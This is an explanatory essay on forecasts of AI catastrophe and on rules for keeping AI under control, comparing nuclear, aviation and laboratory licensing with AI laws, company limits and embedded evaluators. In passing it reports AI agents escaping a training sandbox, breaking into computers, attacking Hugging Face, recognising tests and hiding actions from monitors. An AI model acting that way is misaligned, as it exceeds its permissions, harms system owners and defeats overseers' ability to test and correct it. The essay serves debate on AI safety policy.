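The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. In May and June 2026, the institute asked the panel about a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two possible worlds.

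| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Russell's question concerns the second row. But the panel's question is about deaths, so it would miss a loss of control in which nobody died. The panel's question about democracy is closer to gradual disempowerment. If progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040.

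Many of the same people expect AI to do good. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the spring of 2026, 57.5% of experts predicted a positive effect on the United States over twenty years, compared with 42.0% of the public. Someone can expect a good outcome and still see a one-in-ten chance of a terrible one.

Medians also don't show how far apart experts are. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people from opposing camps debated how dangerous AI is in 2023. The concerned group put the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise found no agreement among experts on how likely people are to lose control of AI.

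AI models agree with one another much more closely than researchers do. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models the general question from 2023. The middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for researchers. Most models named loss of control as the most likely cause. Kauk doesn't treat their answers as independent judgments, because the models have probably learned from published polls, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

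### Four judgments and their grounds

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of AI debate, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These figures imply a yearly risk of about 6% in the second and third years. If the yearly risk stayed at that level, the chance of such a loss within twelve years would be more than half.

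His first reason is that he thinks AI could take over AI research entirely within several months to several years, and that the six months after that could bring more progress in algorithms than the previous decade. His second is that developers train agents to get as much reward as they can, which may teach the agents to undermine control and hide what they have done. The incidents of 2026 persuaded him that this was more than a theory. He says his numbers express what he believes and that he has no model that produces precise estimates.

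The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has studied the subject for over two decades, is far more pessimistic. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, "the expected outcome is human extinction". MIRI argues that AI will not stop at the human level, that a superintelligence will very probably pursue goals, that those goals will very probably be wrong, and that such a machine would be lethal. To support the first claim, it cites Go, where programs went from never beating the worst human professionals to never losing to the best within a year.

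MIRI and Christiano are closer than they seem, because MIRI's judgment assumes that somebody builds a superintelligence and Christiano's doesn't. Someone who sees a one-in-six chance that anyone will build a superintelligence within three years, and is 90% sure that it would escape control for good, would also arrive at 15%.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, told *The Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that talk of an existential threat was "complete B.S." He argues that language models can't plan and don't understand the physical world. He also argues that the wish to dominate comes from evolution in social animals, not from intelligence, so designers can build machines without it. The attack on Hugging Face weakened his first argument, and the agents behind it did damage without any apparent wish to dominate.

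Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, treat a takeover by misaligned AI as a speculative danger in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades. Organisations would test systems on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones, so a reckless system would fail long before it had much power. Such caution is more typical of hospitals and banks than of AI companies, whose agents did harm during testing. Narayanan and Kapoor have also argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no past cases or accepted theory to base them on. The same objection applies to very low estimates.

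Other well-known estimates measure different things, so they can't simply be averaged with these. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) cites Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%, and Amodei, who saw a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

### Whether to build it, and who should decide

The most detailed public poll on superintelligence comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for a prohibition. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Transformer's *Meghan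 Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits this figure into 30% who said never and 34% who wanted proof first.

Before respondents rated the benefits and risks of superhuman AI, they read a description of it, which Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reproduces. The description mentions both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", and states that many researchers think expert-level AI could lead to superhuman AI within months or even weeks. Most Americans form their opinions without reading anything like it.

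Respondents most often said that international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations should decide whether and how to develop such AI. The companies came fourth, although people who knew least about AI's abilities put them first.

Other pollsters asked simpler questions. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey of 1,509 adults from the summer of 2025. YouGov surveyed 1,770 adults for Yahoo that October, according to Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) gives that poll's results on control. A year later, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC ran a poll, which Ortutay and Sanders (2026) describe in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

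| Poll | What it asked Americans | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, 2025 | Pause AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until regulations are stronger? | 67% in favour, 16% against |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | How should superhuman AI be developed? | 30% never, 34% only once confirmed safe and controllable |
| YouGov, 2025 | Will AI become too advanced for humans to control? | 63% somewhat or very likely |
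| AP-NORC, 2026 | How important is it that government keeps AI under human control? | About 80% extremely or very important |
| AP-NORC, 2026 | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Public opposition therefore looks stronger or weaker depending on how the answers are grouped. Nearly two thirds of people oppose building superintelligence now, counting both "never" and "not yet" answers. But only a minority answered "never", so most would accept it under some conditions. This fits CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. Opposition is higher than the "never" share when people are asked about companies: *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

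Answers to questions about fear are just as sensitive to wording. The Future of Life Institute cites a YouGov poll of March 2025 in which 37% were concerned that AI could end the human race. Seven months later, 53% told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. Either opinion moved very quickly or the wording made much of the difference, since people who expect AI to destroy humanity would presumably also be concerned about it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in September 2026 that 73% were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. These polls can't show how far the break-ins of that summer changed people's minds, because none used the same question before and after.

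People also approve of incompatible policies when pollsters offer them one at a time. Among the AI workers in Bryson Gillette's sample, slow and heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, yet 52% also supported unrestricted development.

### How many people support a handover

No pollster appears to have asked the public directly about a handover. The Bryson Gillette poll came closest, with 65% calling the replacement of human decision-making a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. The share was 75% among people who knew most about AI's abilities and 49% among those who knew least. But neither this question nor AP-NORC's specified that the AI would be fully aligned, so many respondents may have been rejecting an AI that supporters of a handover wouldn't trust either.

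For the AI safety community, the only figure is Teslo's informal guess that 30–40% support a handover. A survey to replace it would need a random sample from a list of the community's members, for example everyone who has published at certain venues or works at certain organisations. It would need separate questions about delegation, a mandate that voters can end, and a permanent transfer. It would also need to distinguish what people expect from what they want.

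About 400 answers would give a margin of error of just under 5 points, but differences in who replies could skew the result by more than that. If 20% of the community supported a handover and supporters were twice as likely to reply, 33% of the answers would be in favour.

### Opinion as evidence

The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by about 2050. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in November 2026 that an Anthropic mathematician and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis that month. This is consistent with the panel's forecast, though probably very few of its experts expected a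 proof so soon.

Framing affects dates as well as risks. Respondents to the same 2023 survey gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites an experiment in which a change of wording altered estimates of existential risk by a factor of 750,000. Grace and colleagues explain that estimates fell when people saw the odds of other rare events before answering.

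Forecasters don't always guess too low. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that its participants had been about right on test scores for 2025, too low on revenue, and too high on how much the public would care. Still, the mathematical forecasts were far too slow. By LEAP's figures, a catastrophe by 2100 is five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. Experts who find progress faster than they expected should therefore raise their estimates of risk, unless they have also found a reason to think control is easier. But nobody can test an estimate of irreversible loss of control against past cases, as people test weather forecasts.

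Polls are better evidence of what people would accept. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 16% of respondents were content for superhuman AI to go ahead through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. A government seeking broader consent would have to win over the 34% who would accept it once someone had confirmed that people could control it. The poll didn't cover what would count as confirmation or whom respondents would trust to give it.

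## Rules for keeping control, compared with nuclear power, biology and aviation

Licensing bodies in older industries decided long ago what counts as confirmation that a product is safe, who gives it and at what stage. They set a numerical limit on how often a disaster may occur for reactors and airliners, but not for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

### Reactors, airliners and laboratories

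An American company needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build a reactor and to load its fuel. Engineers estimate how often accidents would damage the core, and the NRC's benchmark is less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. The world has about 400 power reactors, so if each just met the benchmark, one core would be damaged about every 25 years. The actual record is worse, with five cores melted in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or one in 4,000. One was at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima.

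For airliners, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants each kind of catastrophic failure to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Regulators based this figure on the past rate of serious accidents, about one in a million flight hours. About a tenth of those accidents came from faults in the aircraft's systems, so regulators aimed for one in ten million for all such faults together. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, and divided by 100 to get the limit for each.

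Engineers calculate the figure from the failure rates of the parts because they can't confirm it by flying. One aircraft would need 114,000 years to log a billion hours. If two pumps fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Software doesn't wear out like a pump, so regulators don't ask for its failure rate. Instead, they require developers to trace the code to written requirements and to test it more thoroughly if its failure would be more serious.

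The system still depends on honest assumptions about people. Boeing gave its 737 MAX software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing did not class a malfunction as catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. The FAA had delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing's own staff. Two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

American laboratories need approval from the Federal Select Agent Program before they may hold the most dangerous germs. Inspectors check the building, the procedures and the staff, but nobody has to show an accident rate. Some barriers do have performance figures. A standard filter stops at least 99.97% of the particles that are hardest to catch, so two in a row should let through about one in eleven million, if they fail independently. But germs can leave by other routes. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus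 probably escaped through leaky drains at Pirbright in southern England. The ministry that licensed the site was also a major customer of the institute there. Britain later gave inspection to a separate safety regulator.

### What AI developers must show

| Product | Who judges it | What the developer must show | Before which step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor, US | NRC | Safe behaviour in specified accidents; core damage less than about once in 10,000 reactor-years | Construction and fuel loading |
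| Airliner, US | FAA | Each catastrophic failure less than once in a billion flight hours, and none from a single fault | Carrying passengers |
| High-containment laboratory, US | Federal Select Agent Program | Sound barriers, procedures and staff | Receiving the germ |
| Frontier AI, company frameworks | The company | Safeguards that match the dangerous abilities its tests find | Usually release, sometimes further development |
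| High-risk AI system, EU | Often the provider itself | That people can understand, overrule and stop it | Sale or use |
| Most capable general-purpose models, EU | The European Commission, which can investigate but does not license | Tests, risk reduction and security | Release, with continuing duties afterwards |
| Frontier AI, California | No licensing body; the attorney general can sue | A published safety framework and a report on the model | Release |

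Company frameworks are the oldest of the AI rules. Anthropic published the first in 2023 and modelled its safety levels loosely on those of biology laboratories. Under such a framework, a company lists abilities it considers dangerous, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It tests its models for these abilities and promises stronger safeguards for any model that has them. The company also sets the standard and judges the results itself, and it can change either. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

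The European Union's AI Act comes closest to writing human control into law. Article 14 covers high-risk uses, including AI that manages the safe running of an electricity supply. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, ignore its output and stop it. Another article requires them to have the training and authority for the job. In the earlier power grid example, these rules would require a way to stop the AI and someone qualified to do it, but they would not require the company to keep enough dispatchers to run the grid afterwards. Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but in 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it until as late as December 2027.

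The Act places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. They must test these models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand information, restrict a model's sale and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market, and a model of that kind led the attack on Hugging Face.

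California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Its main duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and send California summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, but a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count even if no one is killed or injured. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties.

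*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends this light approach as a way to gather evidence. Lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early, but they leave people exposed if they wait, so California lets companies design their own precautions and has officials check what they disclose. New York and Illinois have similar laws. The paper also concedes that California will need better information on serious incidents and a way to deal with AI that automates AI research.

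The two AI laws use thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 training operations only to determine which models they cover. Neither sets a numerical limit on risk comparable to the nuclear benchmark of one damaged core in 10,000 reactor-years.

### Why the older rules fit AI badly

A regulator could set such a figure, but nobody could show that a model met it. Suppose a model completes three million test tasks without doing harm. If the tests are a fair sample of its later work, statisticians can be 95% confident that it does harm less than once in a million tasks. At that limit, a model that performed a billion tasks a day could still do harm 1,000 times daily. And the tests are a fair sample only if the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested.

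Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust only during them. Engineers had to write that software, but a capable model might recognise a test and adapt to it without anyone planning this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists models' awareness of being tested among the reasons that testing a finished model is not enough.

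Testing at release also comes too late for the risks of internal use that Apollo Research warns about. Reactors and germ laboratories are a better guide here than airliners, because a dangerous prototype aircraft mainly threatens its test crew. Reactors and germ laboratories need approval before the fuel or the germ arrives. The equivalent for AI would be approval before training or internal use starts.

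Rules for AI are also harder to enforce. After the second 737 MAX crash, regulators around the world grounded the whole fleet of nearly 400 aircraft within days. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a wallet, and no regulator can recall every copy once somebody has published or stolen it. But if a developer keeps a model on its own computers, it can repair or withdraw every copy at once, which is easier than doing the same for a fleet of aircraft.

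The deepest difficulty with AI is the lack of a theory. Physicists had a theory they could use to assess whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the air, and aircraft engineers can calculate the load on a wing before anyone builds it. Nobody can derive from an AI model's design and training data what it will be able to do, let alone what it will try to do.

### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders compared superintelligence to nuclear power and proposed an international inspectorate like the one for atomic energy. But they opposed licences and audits for less capable AI, according to AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI 'Superintelligence' is Like Nuclear Power*. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman on 30 November 2026, calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

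The statement has two principles: the limits may loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a developer must show that it has sufficient safeguards before it passes each threshold. Its reasoning is unusual for an AI company. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the warning that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", which is an argument against handing over control as well as against carelessness.

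The first threshold would depend on monitorability, meaning whether developers can still reliably keep track of what a model is doing. This is a sensible start because it ties the limit to something that control requires. A regulator could measure monitorability by planting known misbehaviour in a model's records and counting how much the monitors catch, though the count would not cover kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to plant. Monitorability can also fall without any rise in ability, as happened when training errors at Google and Anthropic affected models' written reasoning, so developers would need to repeat the test after each change in training.

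To measure progress between thresholds, OpenAI favours perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it hasn't seen before and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the tokens that actually follow had probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

For three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that training a better predictor is the main source of a model's intelligence, and that other methods mostly make use of what prediction has produced. He is OpenAI's chief scientist, and he published the company's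 scores although they help its competitors.

Different companies' scores are hard to compare. Suppose two models give the same long passage exactly the same probability, 2^(−400), but one divides it into 200 tokens and the other into 100. Their perplexities are 4 and 16, though they predict the passage equally well. Developers could fix this by counting characters instead of tokens. Differences in training data are harder to correct for, because they make some passages easier for one model to predict than for another.

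A more serious problem is that the score misses a lot. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, have similar scores because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason at length. A limit on perplexity alone would have treated the two models as equals. The score has improved sharply since GPT-5.3, but Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may partly be an artefact of measurement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

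Perplexity also doesn't measure a model's ability relative to people's, which is what OpenAI wants to limit. Researchers led by Buck Shlegeris found in 2022 that people were already worse than a small language model at predicting the next token. AI passed human ability on this measure years before it could do most human work.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the statement doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it or what would happen to one that didn't. OpenAI did make one sacrifice when it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training sandbox. But a company can change a limit it sets for itself, and Faisal observes that Altman and Brockman don't mention government.

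### Amodei's speed limits

Dario Amodei wants a law. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that two things had changed his mind about the speed of AI development. AI's growing role in AI research had made progress drastically faster since the summer, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a determined group of agents might do. He thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much about misbehaviour from them. Today's models offer plenty to study, and he believes an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the danger.

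His plan has three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, limits on speed set jointly by democratic governments and companies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian states. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added an outline for American legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and government agencies or licensed testers would test the model. The government could block training and internal use as well as release, so the decision would rest with it, roughly as it does for a reactor. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's further conditions that states should remain free to go beyond the federal law and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits.

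The most original proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. This would slow the loop in which AI builds better AI. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. It has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the AI Futures Project (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, perhaps slightly more. Research continues during the delay, so the delayed model can start from better methods. The waiting periods postpone dangerous capabilities for longer because they apply again to every new model.

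| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, for every improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and the six weeks may be more useful than they appear if Anthropic uses them to improve security. Still, even the longest delay in the table is well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore require an international agreement. Given the state of the science, he also doubts officials could judge whether a model's safeguards match its abilities. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Such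 a cap is like a speed limit, which the police can enforce without judging how dangerous each driver is.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Any limit needs someone to check it. Amodei proposes outside evaluators with "employee-like access" and cites the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors have a mixed record. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve found that its supervisors had noticed serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

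Nuclear power is a closer model. The NRC stations its own inspectors at every American nuclear power plant, and its rules give them the same immediate access as regular employees. The plant cannot choose the inspectors, send them away, or veto what they report.

AI evaluators started with much less. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, the reviewers saw only the report itself. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto or redact the review but did neither. In September, a letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for evaluators working inside OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) then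 reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published two days after that report, announced that METR staff had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish their findings. Anthropic wants evaluators to be independent, so they cannot own shares in the company. Six METR employees began working at Anthropic with company equipment. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

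OpenAI's version is narrower. Altman had promised employee-level access in September, but the agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire cover particular projects. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the terms. Apollo Research has six people there for four months, and METR's first assessment of misaligned behaviour concerns a single training run, although it is OpenAI's largest of its kind. If an employee tells Apollo's team that a monitor was switched off during training, Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask for confidential details to be removed, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

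AI safety researchers told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the programme falls far short of the promise. They are right, but the terms allow outsiders more than they had a year earlier, and an evaluator who can report a refusal has some leverage. The evaluators' main weakness is that they are there by invitation, and neither they nor any government could have stopped the training run they were assessing.

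### Russell's case for safety by construction

All these measures involve examining an AI that someone has already built or begun to build. Russell calls this a trap. He compares it to trying to make safe whatever is inside an alien spaceship that has landed, a task he considers hopeless. He wants developers to build systems from parts they understand, combined in ways they can analyse, as the builders of aircraft and nuclear plants do.

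Russell imagines an alternative history of aviation in which the industry breeds ever larger birds until they can carry passengers, instead of improving the Wright brothers' machine. The FAA refuses to certify the birds because in tests they eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean. The breeders answer that nobody can give firm assurances about a bird, and they lobby Congress to abolish the rules. Russell argues that the breeders chose to use birds, just as AI companies chose to use large neural networks. If the companies cannot make confident statements about the safety of those networks, he thinks, regulators should not lower the standard to accommodate that choice.

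Russell would begin with red lines, acts that are clearly unacceptable and easy to define, because "safe" is too vague to prove. An AI would not be allowed to copy itself without permission, break into other computers or help terrorists build biological weapons. The developer would have to prove in advance that its system will not cross these lines. A detector that nobody can remove and an off switch would serve as backups. Computers would refuse to run any program that arrived without a proof their hardware could check, so the rule would also bind people who ignore regulators. Where no such proof is possible, Russell suggests restricting AI to choosing the next valid step in a mathematical argument, which would keep it useful but leave it no way to lie.

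The red line on break-ins looks well chosen after 2026, when models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all crossed it. The same incidents also show how hard it would be to prove that a system won't cross it. Hardware can check that a program never touches memory it shouldn't, but whether a login is a break-in depends on who owns the machine and what they have agreed to, which isn't written in the program. Airliner regulators accept calculation, testing and decades of accident reports rather than requiring mathematical proof. Nobody has a system built in Russell's way that can do the work of today's models, so in practice his rule would ban frontier models for some time. He would probably accept that, since he says the alternative to provably beneficial AI is to have no computers at all.

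### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor object to special licences for nearly the opposite reason. In "AI as Normal Technology", they base their forecast of slow change on the history of electricity. Factories needed about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work.

Like Sienicki and Sienicki, they separate capability from power, which they say depends on the permissions people give a model. They therefore see control as a familiar engineering task of limiting access, keeping logs, installing circuit breakers and requiring approval for risky steps, and they expect this work to make up a growing share of human jobs. Ordinary regulation and the market also help. The robotaxi company Cruise lost its California permit after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and its owner later closed the service, while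 its more careful rival Waymo expanded.

They also argue that the model is often the wrong place for a safeguard. A model asked to write a polite email to an employee cannot detect whether the sender is a manager or a fraudster, but the recipient's mail filter may be able to. Society should therefore invest in resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover, by strengthening defences like this where attacks arrive. They think restricting advanced AI to a few licensed companies would make things worse, because everyone would depend on the same few systems and be exposed to the same faults.

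This argument is persuasive about fraud and most other misuse, where there are many attackers and each does limited damage. Resilience also worked in 2026, when a software repository's automatic defences removed the malicious package that Mythos 5 had published. The claim that capability isn't power is less persuasive. OpenAI's agents had no permission to use the internet or enter anyone's servers, but they did both by finding security holes, so a sufficiently capable system can gain power that nobody gave it. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that these were faults in ordinary security, and that better sandboxes would have contained the agents. It is disputed whether such sandboxes would also contain much stronger models.

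### Where the two sides expect different things

The camps are closer on policy than in their slogans. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor co-wrote a statement with Kokotajlo and others who worked on *AI 2027*. They agreed that alignment was unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, that companies should be more open and that a secret burst of AI self-improvement would be bad. They even agreed that AI able to do everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread soon. Most of their remaining disagreement is about what will happen, and some of it can be tested.

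| Question | AI as normal technology | The case for pacing |
|---|---|---|
| What happens once AI does most AI research? | Slow experiments and cautious customers keep change gradual | Abilities outrun the work of making them safe |
| Can AI alone clearly beat trained people with AI tools at political forecasting and persuasion? | No | Yes, by a growing margin |
| Where do the most dangerous failures begin? | In products, while the stakes are still small | Inside the developers, before release |
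| Do limits on access hold as models improve? | Yes, with good engineering | Only until models can get around them |

In the most specific forecast, Amodei worried in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies that defenders with similar AI would contain such an attack. If no such damage has occurred by the end of September 2027, both sides can claim to have been right, because Amodei was describing what a swarm could do if developers failed to improve their safeguards.

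Repeated tests would be more informative. Evaluators could give each new generation of models the same task inside the best sandbox engineers can build, and record how often the models get out. If the rate stays near zero as the models improve, ordinary security is keeping up. If it climbs, permissions are becoming a weaker form of control. The evaluators now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic are among the few outsiders who could run such a test on unreleased models.
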